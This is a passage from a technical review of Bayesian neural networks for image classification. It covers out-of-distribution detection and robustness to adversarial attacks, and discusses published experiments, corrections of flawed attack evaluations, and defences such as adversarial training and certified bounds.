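The unfamiliar classes were graded by difficulty separately for each classifier and detector, using the detector's average confidence on 150 images from each class. Higher confidence meant a harder class. The classes were then sorted by difficulty and formed into groups of 1,000. Eleven groups, ranging from the easiest to the hardest, were used for the test, with different images of the same classes. The viceroy butterfly, which is near the hard end, differs from the monarch by one black line across the hindwing, and every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. In the hardest group, detection was close to chance for all the models.

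Galil and colleagues tested MC dropout by running 30 passes, averaging the softmax probabilities and taking the entropy of the average. This detected unfamiliar classes better than ordinary softmax confidence did, especially in the easier groups. But the procedure both adds random masks and replaces the top probability with entropy. Most of the gain remained when they computed the entropy of a single ordinary pass. Using 30 passes improved detection only slightly further at most levels of difficulty, though a few models became much better or much worse.

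Entropy alone can help because it uses all 1,000 probabilities, so it can differ between inputs that have the same softmax confidence. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.6, which is the softmax confidence. The entropy is 0.97 bits if one other class has the remaining 0.4, and 4.96 bits if the 0.4 is spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

The choice of classifier made a large difference too. A large vision transformer came first with every detector tested. It did best when its highest raw class score was used without the softmax, which improved its detection by 10.6% and needs only one pass. Most other models got worse with raw scores.

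Dropout can still perform best in some applications. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested detectors on brain signals from people imagining movements, which a computer interface has to classify. MC dropout had the best median AUROC on two datasets, at 60% and 74%, and a deep ensemble did on the third, at 69%. MC dropout's lead over the other methods was statistically significant, but an AUROC of 60% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

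### HMC against detectors without a posterior

Izmailov and colleagues tested detection with HMC samples, which come closer to the exact posterior. They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and scored each image by the confidence of the averaged prediction. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training data, or from the house-number dataset, whose images do not.

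| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC, house numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| HMC | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| ODIN | 85.8 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 88.2 | 99.1 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector each use one ordinary network. ODIN raises the softmax temperature and alters the image slightly in the direction that increases the top class's probability, a change that tends to help familiar images more. The Mahalanobis detector ignores the predicted probabilities. It records the network's internal signals for the training images, fits a Gaussian to them for each class, and measures how far a new image's signals h lie from the nearest class centre μ:

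distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where Σ is the covariance of the signals. The covariance puts the distance in units of normal variation. If one signal usually varies by 1 and another, independent of it, by 10, a shift of 5 counts as 5 in the first and as 0.5 in the second.

HMC beat the deep ensemble by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.9 on house numbers. The Mahalanobis detector beat HMC by 2.5 and 11 points. The house numbers should have been easier to detect because they look nothing like the training photographs, but HMC gained little from that difference. Izmailov and colleagues did not report mutual information, which might have given HMC a better score, and their table includes neither MC dropout nor SG-MCMC. Even so, better sampling alone seems unlikely to close a gap of 11 points. In the same study, HMC was the least accurate method on corrupted images but slightly better than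 the ensemble at detection, so a method that is better at detection is not necessarily more accurate on corrupted images.

ODIN is less dependable than this table suggests. Galil and colleagues found that it improved detection for most of their ImageNet classifiers but worsened it for others. The effect on a given classifier could also change with the difficulty of the unfamiliar classes.

### Should the exact posterior detect unfamiliar inputs at all?

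D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even the true posterior is not certain to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs well. Many papers seem to assume otherwise when they test a new approximation on OOD detection. D'Angelo and Henning define an input as OOD if it is unlikely or impossible under the distribution of the training inputs. But Bayes' rule for a classifier or regression model concerns the labels given the inputs, so it doesn't require the sampled networks to disagree wherever inputs are rare.

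Their simplest example has a model with only two hypotheses, g and h, that disagree on every input. The data come from g, so once enough observations rule out h, the posterior puts all its probability on g and no disagreement remains anywhere. For example, let g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. Each observation then favours g by a factor of about e², or 7.4, and after ten observations between 0 and 1, the odds are around 500 million to one. The model is now just as certain at x = 1,000,000 as at x = 0.5, and its certainty is correct because one of the two hypotheses had to be true.

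A neural network can represent vastly more than two functions, so the question becomes which functions its prior favours. D'Angelo and Henning studied this with infinitely wide networks, which are Gaussian processes and allow exact inference for regression. With training inputs x₁ to xₙ, the variance of the function at a new input x is

variance = k(x, x) − Σ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where k is the covariance function, also called the kernel, and the coefficients βᵢ depend on x and the training inputs. The first term is the prior uncertainty at x and the second is the reduction due to the data.

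This formula gives an OOD detector for one standard kernel, the RBF (radial basis function) kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length-scale. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the second term, which reduces it, shrinks as x moves away from the training points. The second term resembles an estimate of how dense the training data are near x, so the variance is high wherever they are sparse.

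The kernel of a ReLU network lacks both properties. Its prior uncertainty varies with the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no way to read its covariance as a distance. An example with one training input illustrates the difference between an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, and an RBF kernel with a length-scale of 1. The training input has length 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and both kernels give a prior variance of 1 at the training input. The remaining variance is as follows.

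| New input | RBF kernel | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the training input | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All zeros | 0.64 | 0 |
| Four times the training input | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The ReLU network shows no uncertainty at the all-zero input, which was not in its training data, because it has no biases and so always outputs zero there. With biases, the output would no longer be fixed at zero. The network also shows fairly little uncertainty at the input four times as large, because it extends a straight line through the origin.

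D'Angelo and Henning found the same kind of mismatch on a two-dimensional problem with data from two Gaussian clusters. The RBF kernel's uncertainty followed the clusters closely, but that of an infinitely wide ReLU network with two layers did not. To check whether infinite width caused the mismatch, they sampled finite networks with HMC, and at moderate widths the uncertainty already looked much like the infinite case. Foong and colleagues had earlier found that HMC was less certain in a gap between two groups of points. The two results are compatible because uncertainty can rise in one gap without following the density of the data in general.

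Their image test used MNIST digits in pairs, such as 0 against 1, with 1,000 training images per pair. An infinitely wide ReLU network was much less certain about one of its own test digits than about one picture of clothing. These two images were the extremes, so they show that such errors occur but not how often. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe acknowledged in an earlier workshop version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), that limited computing power had restricted their experiments to problems with few dimensions. The theory therefore explains how an exact posterior can fail as a detector, while the evidence that it performs modestly on photographs comes mainly from the HMC scores.

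### Detection against generalisation

A prior that helps a model predict well can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning show this with data that follow a repeating wave. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel becomes uncertain outside the range of the data, so it flags inputs there as unfamiliar. With a kernel that allows only periodic functions, the Gaussian process confidently continues the wave in both directions, so it doesn't flag those inputs.

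The periodic kernel predicted held-out data better than the RBF kernel, with a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029. It also had the higher log p(D) (−23.5 against −27.6), so a researcher who compares models by p(D) would choose the kernel that is useless for detecting new inputs. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose. If the wave continues, the confident predictions are right and there is no reason to reject the inputs.

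The EmpCov prior may involve the same tradeoff. It makes predictions on noisy digits more robust by making the sampled networks agree, but it would also remove some of the disagreement that could help detect images that aren't digits.

On real classifiers, accuracy and detection tend to rise together. Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between the two across their 525 models, and of 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth. This suggests that the conflict described in the argument about priors is not the main obstacle for current image classifiers. It does not refute that argument, because the models were single networks with different designs and training data, and the unfamiliar images contained new classes for which no confident answer could be right.

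### Designing the prior over functions

If the usual prior favours the wrong functions, a Bayesian can choose another. One way is to change the network's units. D'Angelo and Henning show that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of cosine units has a kernel close to

σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) exp(−σ_w² ‖x − x′‖² / 2d)

where σ_b² and σ_w² set the prior variances of the biases and weights, and d is the number of inputs. A further term becomes negligible for inputs of moderate size. Apart from constants, this is the RBF kernel, and the network's uncertainty followed the clusters in the same way. Networks built from radial basis units behaved similarly near the data, but their uncertainty faded again far away.

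Another way is to keep the architecture, pick a Gaussian process with the desired behaviour, and find a prior over the weights that reproduces it. The ridgelet prior of Takuo Matsubara and colleagues does this with increasing accuracy as the network grows. Other methods put the prior directly on the functions during approximate inference.

These constructions refute the claim that no Bayesian network can detect unfamiliar inputs, but they do not make detection automatic. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the methods that work backwards from chosen functions need a region of inputs on which to match those functions. In their example, a network of 3,000 tanh units imitated the target process inside that region but behaved quite differently outside it. Unfamiliar inputs are the least likely to fall in a region chosen beforehand, and covering them in advance comes close to training on examples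 of them.

The RBF kernel has its own difficulty with images because it relies on Euclidean distance between inputs. D'Angelo and Henning expect its link with data density to weaken badly as the number of dimensions grows, and two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. The Mahalanobis detector avoids this problem by measuring distance between a trained network's internal activations, and it needs no posterior.

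### Does a classifier's uncertainty answer the right question?

Li and colleagues extended the criticism to non-Bayesian detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A network that separates cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish the two. A picture of an aeroplane may happen to have the features the network uses to identify dogs, and the network can then confidently label it a dog. Conversely, a blurred photograph of a cat can produce high uncertainty although cats are familiar. They say detectors based on internal signals make a similar mistake by treating unusual signals as proof of an unusual input.

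Flagging a blurred cat, which is ambiguous but familiar, is fine for some uses. For example, a hospital that sends doubtful scans to a radiologist wants to catch both ambiguous and unfamiliar cases, and predictive entropy can flag both. An unfamiliar aeroplane that gets a confident prediction is a more serious problem. If all the plausible networks rely on the same features, neither more dropout passes nor a longer Markov chain will flag it.

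Standard benchmarks can easily miss such cases because they test only a few chosen sets of unfamiliar images. D'Angelo and Henning propose instead generating inputs for which the model's uncertainty is lowest and checking whether they resemble the training data. In their two-dimensional example, inputs generated from the RBF kernel's uncertainty could pass this check. They report that Bayesian neural networks in general can have low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

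## Does averaging over sampled networks make a classifier harder to fool?

Averaging over sampled networks appears to give little protection against a competent attack. Two theoretical arguments for protection rely on conditions that real networks do not meet. Early experiments also suggested protection, but *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) traced several of these results to errors in the attack code. A test of SGLD also found strong protection, but its attack probably shared one of those errors.

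### One-step and iterated attacks

Training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here L is the loss for the correct label, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sign function gives +1, −1 or 0. No pixel changes by more than ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the brightness range.

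Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large increase in the loss when each change raises it. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and the loss has a slope of 0.05 or −0.05 in each. FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, so the loss rises by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.9 if the slopes stay constant. The effects of same-sized changes in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the loss by only √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14.

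Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x ← clip( x + α · sign(∇L) )

The clip function moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. PGD is usually much stronger than FGSM because it can follow a curved loss surface.

Most tests of Bayesian networks use the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the whole model and can draw samples from its posterior. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In either setting, robust accuracy depends on the worst image within the perturbation limit. An attack may not find that image, so high accuracy under attack can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack is weak.

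### Gal and Smith's idealised network

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. First, it must be invariant to every change to an image that leaves the label the same, such as moving a digit sideways, and must classify all the training images with complete certainty. Second, its mutual information must exceed a threshold everywhere except in small regions around the training images and the variants those changes produce.

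In the two-class proof, a prediction is confident if it gives one class a probability above 90%. The network's output changes continuously with the input, so around each training image there is a region where the prediction stays confident and correct. The proof also requires the mutual information to exceed 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 prediction, everywhere outside these regions. Predictive entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so predictions there are less certain than 90/10. Every input therefore gets either a confident correct prediction or an unconfident one.

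This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial only if the network is confident about it. Suppose a network confidently classifies a digit as 7, and an attack makes it favor 1 with 60% probability. The result isn't adversarial under their definition, but the error still lowers robust accuracy. The theorem is therefore mainly relevant to systems that can decline to answer when they are uncertain.

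Gal and Smith also write that they do not claim such a network exists. Nobody can list all the changes that leave a real photograph's label the same. The uncertainty condition is no easier to meet, since D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty of exact ReLU posteriors does not track the training data closely. MC dropout fails this condition more clearly. On MNIST, Gal and Smith found "holes" far from the digits where the mutual information was almost zero under dropout but not under HMC.

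A test of this idea used HMC on 5,000 artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, with an iterated attack that had won a 2017 competition. The table shows how often the attack, or random noise of the same size, changed the label.

| Network | Attack, ε = 0.1 (%) | Noise, ε = 0.1 (%) | Attack, ε = 0.2 (%) | Noise, ε = 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 14 | 10 | 32 | 23 |
| Ordinary | 52 | 3 | 97 | 3 |

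The attack harmed HMC little more than noise did, but it fooled the ordinary network almost every time at the larger limit. However, noise alone fooled HMC several times as often as it fooled the ordinary network, as expected from HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted images. The attack on HMC also sampled a new network for every gradient, so each step followed one network's loss instead of the loss of the averaged prediction.

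### Gradients that cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that averaging over sampled networks removes the gradient an attacker needs.

1. With unlimited data and a wide enough network, training brings the loss to zero on every possible natural image. The loss then has no slope between one natural image and another.
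2. Natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all pixel combinations. Any remaining slope must point off that surface.
3. For each network that fits the data, another fits equally well and has the opposite slope off the surface.
4. If the prior is flat, the two networks have the same posterior probability, so their slopes cancel in the average.

In the earlier example, two pixels have the same value x in every real image. If the correct output is x, a linear network with weights 3 and −2 and another with weights −2 and 3 are both right on every real image. Raising the first pixel by d and lowering the second by d raises the first network's output by 5d and lowers the second's by 5d. Either network alone is easy to attack this way, but the average of their outputs stays at x.

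These are the same undetermined weights that hurt HMC on noisy images. With ReLU units, the averaged prediction can still change once the image has moved some distance. The theorem covers only the slope at the natural image, so it does not show that predictions stay the same throughout the range an attacker may search, and it does not cover attacks that work without gradients.

Real networks also don't meet the theorem's premises. Their training data are limited, their loss is not zero on new images, and their priors are usually Gaussian. The samples come from an approximate posterior, and the slopes from a finite number of samples cancel only partly. Partial cancellation may not help at all, because FGSM uses only the sign of each slope. As Carbone and colleagues acknowledge, a tiny slope with the right sign is as useful to the attacker as a large one. They add that no rigorous test can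 show how close a network is to the limit where the theorem holds.

In a follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as partly a conjecture, because the existence of an opposite network does not guarantee that networks with opposite slopes have equal total probability. They proved the cancellation for infinitely wide networks, which are Gaussian processes, assuming that the data lie on a flat surface such as a line or plane. They expect it to hold approximately for curved surfaces. They also point out that only the average slope vanishes, not the slopes of the individual networks.

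A small regression experiment supports the proof. Its two inputs are always equal, so the data lie on a line. In a network with 512 hidden units, the average slope off that line was 0.013 for HMC and 0.123 for an ordinary network. With 16 units, the slopes were 0.056 and 0.434. Assuming less noise in the data raised the HMC slope at 512 units to 0.048. HMC therefore reduced the slope in this simple case, but so did widening the ordinary network.

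The evidence from images is harder to interpret. Carbone and colleagues reported that, with ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the accuracy of HMC was 96% under FGSM and 97% under PGD, but only 85% under random noise of the same size. The noise must have caused errors on images where PGD failed to, so the robust accuracy could not have been above about 85%. Noise did more damage than either attack in three of their four combinations of dataset and method. They took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, but it is equally a sign that the attacks were not working.

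In the follow-up, Bortolussi and colleagues reported 86.4% for HMC under PGD at the same limit, compared with 50.8% for mean-field variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. HMC was less accurate on clean images, at 91.4% against 98.4%. A black-box attack that estimates slopes from small changes in the predictions also had less success against the Bayesian networks. This attack does not use the networks' gradients, but it can fail for a similar reason if the predictions are so close to 0 or 1 that small changes to the image do not alter them.

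### SGLD ensembles under attack

Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020) attacked SGLD ensembles in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*. They ran SGLD for a million steps on small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, saving the weights every 100 steps. For comparison, they trained the same networks in the ordinary way and distilled each ensemble into a single student network. They attacked only images that the models had classified correctly, using FGSM and 40-step PGD with perturbation limits from 0.05 to 0.3 on MNIST and from 0.005 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

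Both attacks succeeded much less often against the SGLD ensembles than against the ordinary networks. Larger ensembles were more accurate and harder to attack. The students gained only a little robustness, and only when they trained on noisier images, but this training lowered their accuracy on clean images.

An attack on thousands of networks needs a lot of memory, so Vadera and colleagues handled one network at a time. They computed its gradient, added it to a running total and moved on to the next. They did not even have to store the networks, because rerunning SGLD from the same starting weights and random seed recreates them. The calculation relies on the formula

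∇L(ensemble) = (1/K) Σ ∇L(wₖ)

where K is the number of networks and wₖ the weights of each. Vadera and colleagues write that this follows from the prediction being an average. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022), however, the two researchers point out that the equality holds for losses that are linear in the prediction, and in general not for cross-entropy, the loss that Vadera and colleagues used.

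### Average loss and loss of the average

Suppose an ensemble has two networks, which give the true class probabilities of p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1. The attacker has already fooled the second network and still has to fool the first. The average of the two losses is

−½ (log p₁ + log p₂)

and its gradient is

−½ (∇p₁/0.9 + ∇p₂/0.1)

The fooled network thus gets nine times the weight of the other. The ensemble, though, predicts with the average probability, whose loss is −log[(p₁ + p₂)/2]. The gradient of that is

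−(∇p₁ + ∇p₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

which weights the networks equally.

The two gradients can point in opposite directions. For example, a small change to the image might lower p₂ from 0.10 to 0.09 and raise p₁ from 0.90 to 0.95. An attack on the average loss would make this change because it raises that loss from 1.20 to 1.23. But the change also raises the ensemble's probability for the true class from 0.50 to 0.52, which makes the ensemble harder to fool.

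The imbalance gets worse as the networks disagree more. If p₂ were 0.001, the fooled network would have 900 times the weight of the other, even though lowering p₂ to zero would reduce the average by only 0.0005. The wrong gradient therefore weakens an attack most on ensembles whose members disagree, which is the kind Bayesian methods are supposed to produce.

This may explain part of the result for SGLD. Vadera and colleagues attacked the ordinary networks and the students at full strength, because a single network has nothing to average, but used a weaker method on the ensembles. They attributed the students' weakness to distillation, which may fail to copy the ensemble's predictions away from the training data. Alternatively, the ensembles may also have been easy to fool, and the attack missed it.

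That is an inference, and the size of the effect is unknown. If all the sampled networks give the true class about the same probability, the two gradients are nearly the same. Networks saved from one SGLD run with a small, constant learning rate may be quite similar. Feng and colleagues did not re-test this paper or any SG-MCMC method. Two later papers, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), tested networks trained with variational inference, so they do not answer the question for SGLD either.

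### What Feng and colleagues found

Feng and colleagues found problems in the code behind the experiments by Carbone, Bortolussi and their co-authors. The attacks averaged the gradients of the networks' separate losses, as Vadera and colleagues did. The networks' class scores were also so large that the softmax rounded many predictions to exactly 0 or 1, which made the gradient zero. The attacks used the gradient's sign, which was then also zero, so they left the image unchanged.

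The last problem was that the code applied the softmax function twice. Standard attack software is designed for raw class scores, but a Bayesian network outputs averaged probabilities, which have already been through a softmax. With ten classes, a second softmax turns 100% for the right digit into 23%. If the network gives 100% to a wrong digit, the right one still gets 8.5%. The loss therefore varies only between 1.46 and 2.46, however badly the network does, which gives the attack a much weaker signal to follow.

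Feng and colleagues corrected the loss and divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack. They then tested the altered images on the original, unscaled network. The table shows accuracy on MNIST.

| Method | Test | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Reported | – | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| HMC | Corrected | 95.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Mean-field variational inference | Reported | – | 93.6 | 93.8 |
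| Mean-field variational inference | Corrected | 97.4 | 51.5 | 0.1 |

The comparison is also flawed because Feng and colleagues describe the corrected attack as using a limit of 0.3, while Carbone and colleagues gave 0.1 for the original. Part of the fall may come from larger changes to the images. A result of 2.2% still rules out strong robustness at the limit researchers normally use for MNIST.

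They found similar errors in work by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, who had proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. The attack in that work used the gradient of one randomly chosen network, so it did not target the averaged prediction. With perturbations limited to 0.16, correcting the attack lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2%.

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD, using ten sampled networks at each step. They made the final predictions with 100 samples. The next table gives the accuracy of a small convolutional network on MNIST with a limit of 0.3 and on clothing images with a limit of 0.1. Function-space variational inference is a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs.

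| Method | MNIST, FGSM (%) | MNIST, PGD (%) | Clothing, FGSM (%) | Clothing, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.6 | 32.8 | 6.7 |
| MC dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 2.6 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Function-space variational inference | 41.9 | 0.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary network | 37.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

Under PGD, every method scored below the 10% expected from random guessing, and the ordinary network did slightly better than all the Bayesian ones. Testing with FGSM alone would have given a misleading ranking, because function-space inference kept 42% accuracy on MNIST and mean-field inference 3%, although both scored below 10% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, a larger network scored 4.2% with MC dropout and 4.7% without it when each pixel could change by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

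Because such low scores might hide differences that appear under weaker attacks, Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with smaller attack limits. Robust accuracy then varied a lot with the random seed, the width of the prior and other training settings, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage over ordinary ones. Earlier, in a 2021 doctoral thesis, Arno Blaas had also found no difference in robustness between HMC and an ordinary network on images of digits and clothing.

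The exact posterior might still do better. Feng and colleagues' appendix describes a short HMC run for MNIST, with 100 samples and only 20 steps of size 0.001 between them. Each trajectory therefore had a length of 0.02, compared with 0.702 for Izmailov and colleagues, so the samples may all have come from near one solution. Feng and colleagues' network had about 100,000 weights, and they leave open how larger networks sampled with HMC would behave. They also accept the theory about infinitely wide networks, but dispute that it explains any robustness in practice.

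A convincing test of SGLD would attack the loss of the averaged prediction and check that the gradients do not vanish. Feng and colleagues also recommend raising the limit on how much the attack can change the input to see whether the network eventually fails, because an attack that fails even with very large changes is probably faulty. If PGD still fails, they suggest AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that one of the four searches at random without using gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

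### Fresh randomness at each prediction

MC dropout has one possible advantage over a stored SGLD ensemble. It draws new masks for each prediction, so an attacker cannot know exactly which networks will classify the altered image. An attacker who has the files of an SGLD ensemble knows every network in it.

Däubener and Fischer worked out what this is worth. For a classifier whose scores are linear in the input, the distance an attacker must move an image to change its class is

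distance = lead / (slope × cos θ)

where the lead is the gap between the true class's score and its rival's, the slope is how fast that gap can shrink, and θ is the angle between the attack and the best direction. If the lead is 2 and the slope is 4, a perfect attack needs a distance of 0.5. An attack that is off by 60 degrees needs 1.0, and one that is off by 90 degrees never succeeds.

Because the attacker's networks differ from the ones that make the prediction, the angle is never quite zero. Drawing more networks for the attack reduces the angle, and in their experiments it lowered accuracy for every model. The number of networks used for the prediction made no difference. Under a one-step attack based on 100 samples, a CIFAR-10 network with a dropout rate of 0.3 kept 42.8% accuracy, and one with a rate of 0.6 kept 47.0%. Both were about 93% accurate on clean images.

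A higher dropout rate helped by only four points, and the attack was mild. Däubener and Fischer limited the total length of the change to 0.3, while the limit of 8/255 per pixel value that Feng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 allows a total length of up to 1.74. Under that limit and the stronger PGD attack, dropout made no useful difference.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which attacks the training images and teaches the network to classify the results correctly. It looks for the weights w that minimise the average of

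max L(x + δ, y, w), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

PGD finds an approximate maximum for each batch before each weight update. With 10 attack steps, one update takes roughly 11 times as many gradient calculations as usual. Feng and colleagues write that only results based on adversarial training have withstood nearly a decade of scrutiny at the standard limits.

In Adv-BNN, Xuanqing Liu and colleagues (2018) combined adversarial training with Bayesian inference. They trained a variational network on images that they attacked during training, hoping that random weights would add to the protection. Roland Zimmermann replied in 2019 that the robustness fell significantly when the attacker averaged gradients over the sampled networks. Feng and colleagues add that the remaining robustness might come entirely from the adversarial training. Testing this would require giving an ordinary network the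 same adversarial training and comparing the two under Zimmermann's attack.

Bao Gia Doan and colleagues (2022) identified another problem with Adv-BNN. Training every sampled network directly on attacked images can make the approximate posterior collapse, so the networks no longer differ much. They added an objective based on information gain to prevent this. According to Feng and colleagues, such studies measured only the accuracy of the predictions under attack, not whether the uncertainty estimates also stayed reliable.

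Feng and colleagues also object that this is no longer Bayesian inference in the original model. Replacing the training images with attacked ones changes the likelihood, so the result does not approximate the original posterior. That may not matter to someone who mainly wants a robust classifier, but the uncertainty estimates need a new justification because they no longer follow from the stated model and data.

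*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) offers one by changing the loss openly. It defines a robust posterior, which multiplies the prior by a term based on the worst-case loss instead of the ordinary one. In linear regression, this loss has a simple form. Moving the input by a length of at most ε changes the prediction w·x by at most ε‖w‖, so the worst squared error is

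( |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖ )²

With an ordinary error of 1, weights of length 2 and ε = 0.1, the squared error rises from 1 to 1.44. Large weights therefore become less probable, much as they do under weight decay. In the paper's experiments, the robust posterior consistently improved robustness. The paper also derives upper bounds on the expected error on new data, with and without an attack. This work is mostly about linear models, and neural networks have no such simple formula for the worst case.

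*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* instead models uncertainty about the attacker. During training, it draws altered images from a probability distribution, for example by adding Gaussian noise to a one-step attack or by mixing several kinds of attack. Its tests on MNIST include attacks on both accuracy and uncertainty estimates, as Feng and colleagues had urged.

### Certified bounds

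A certificate guarantees that no attack can alter the prediction by changing the input within a stated limit. One method tracks the range of values each unit can take. If a pixel x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit's input of 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and a ReLU turns that into a range from 0 to 0.2. In a Bayesian network the weights vary too. If the weight can be anything from 1.9 to 2.1 instead of exactly 2, the unit's input ranges from −0.24 to 0.26. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the guarantees are usually limited to small changes.

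Matthew Wicker and colleagues used this method to certify Bayesian networks, and in 2021 they built it into training. Feng and colleagues found the same errors in the attacks used to evaluate the 2021 work. The paper reported a robust accuracy of 40% for HMC on clothing images with a perturbation limit of 0.1, but Feng and colleagues expect about 6% after correction. The errors affect the measured accuracy under attack, which is separate from the certified bound.

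Randomised smoothing, a method from Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, gets a certificate by averaging over noisy copies of the image instead of over networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy and takes the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed length is 0.32. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so this covers a change of about 1.5/255 in every value at once, less than a fifth of the standard limit of 8/255.

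## Can uncertainty expose inputs chosen by an attacker?

Uncertainty exposes many attacks designed without regard to the detector, but neither MC dropout nor HMC has reliably exposed an attacker who knows the model. An attack that makes a network confident in the wrong class often lowers the network's uncertainty as a side effect. Detection can therefore still fail, even though the system only has to flag the altered image and decline to answer, not classify it correctly. HMC failed less badly than dropout in a white-box comparison, but weaknesses in the test make the size of the gap hard to trust.

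### Variance across dropout passes

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that an attack pushes an image off the thin surface of natural images, where dropout networks should disagree. They ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and computed

U(x) = average of ‖pₜ‖² − ‖average of pₜ‖²

where pₜ is the list of class probabilities from pass t, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares. This equals the variance of each class probability across the passes, added up over the classes. If two passes give 90/10 and 10/90, the sum of squares is 0.82 for each pass and 0.50 for their average, so U = 0.32. If the passes agree, U is 0.

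They altered only images that the network had classified correctly. The table shows how often each attack raised the dropout variance above that of the original image.

| Attack | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 92.2 | 74.7 |
| Many steps, stopping at the first error | 99.2 | 83.4 |
| Many steps, continuing well past the first error | 60.7 | 4.0 |
| Few pixels changed, saliency-map method | 98.7 | 93.5 |
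| Few pixels changed, Carlini–Wagner method | 98.5 | 92.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack that continued past the first error raised the variance for only 4% of images. A likely explanation is that the variance mostly measures how close an image is to the boundary between two classes. Just past the boundary, some masks still give the old label and others the new one, but further in, they all give the same wrong label.

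Feinman and colleagues combined the variance with a score for how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the new image in the network's last hidden layer. Together they had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on house numbers. These figures do not show how well dropout works alone. On the longer CIFAR-10 attack, for example, the combined detector scored 95.4%, but the density score fell for 98.8% of the attacked images and could have detected them without dropout.

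Li and Gal also found encouraging results on MNIST, measuring uncertainty by the predictive entropy from ten dropout passes. Under a one-step attack, an ordinary network became confident in wrong labels, while the dropout networks made errors but were very uncertain about them. A second, iterated attack tried to turn other digits into a 0. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps, and by the time they became confident, the images looked like zeros to a person. Li and Gal called these results initial, and neither attack tried to lower the uncertainty.

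### An attacker who knows about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published detectors, including one based on dropout variance. With 30 forward passes, it caught 96% of the adversarial images from two older attacks on MNIST and raised a false alarm on fewer than 1% of normal images. Against their own stronger attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

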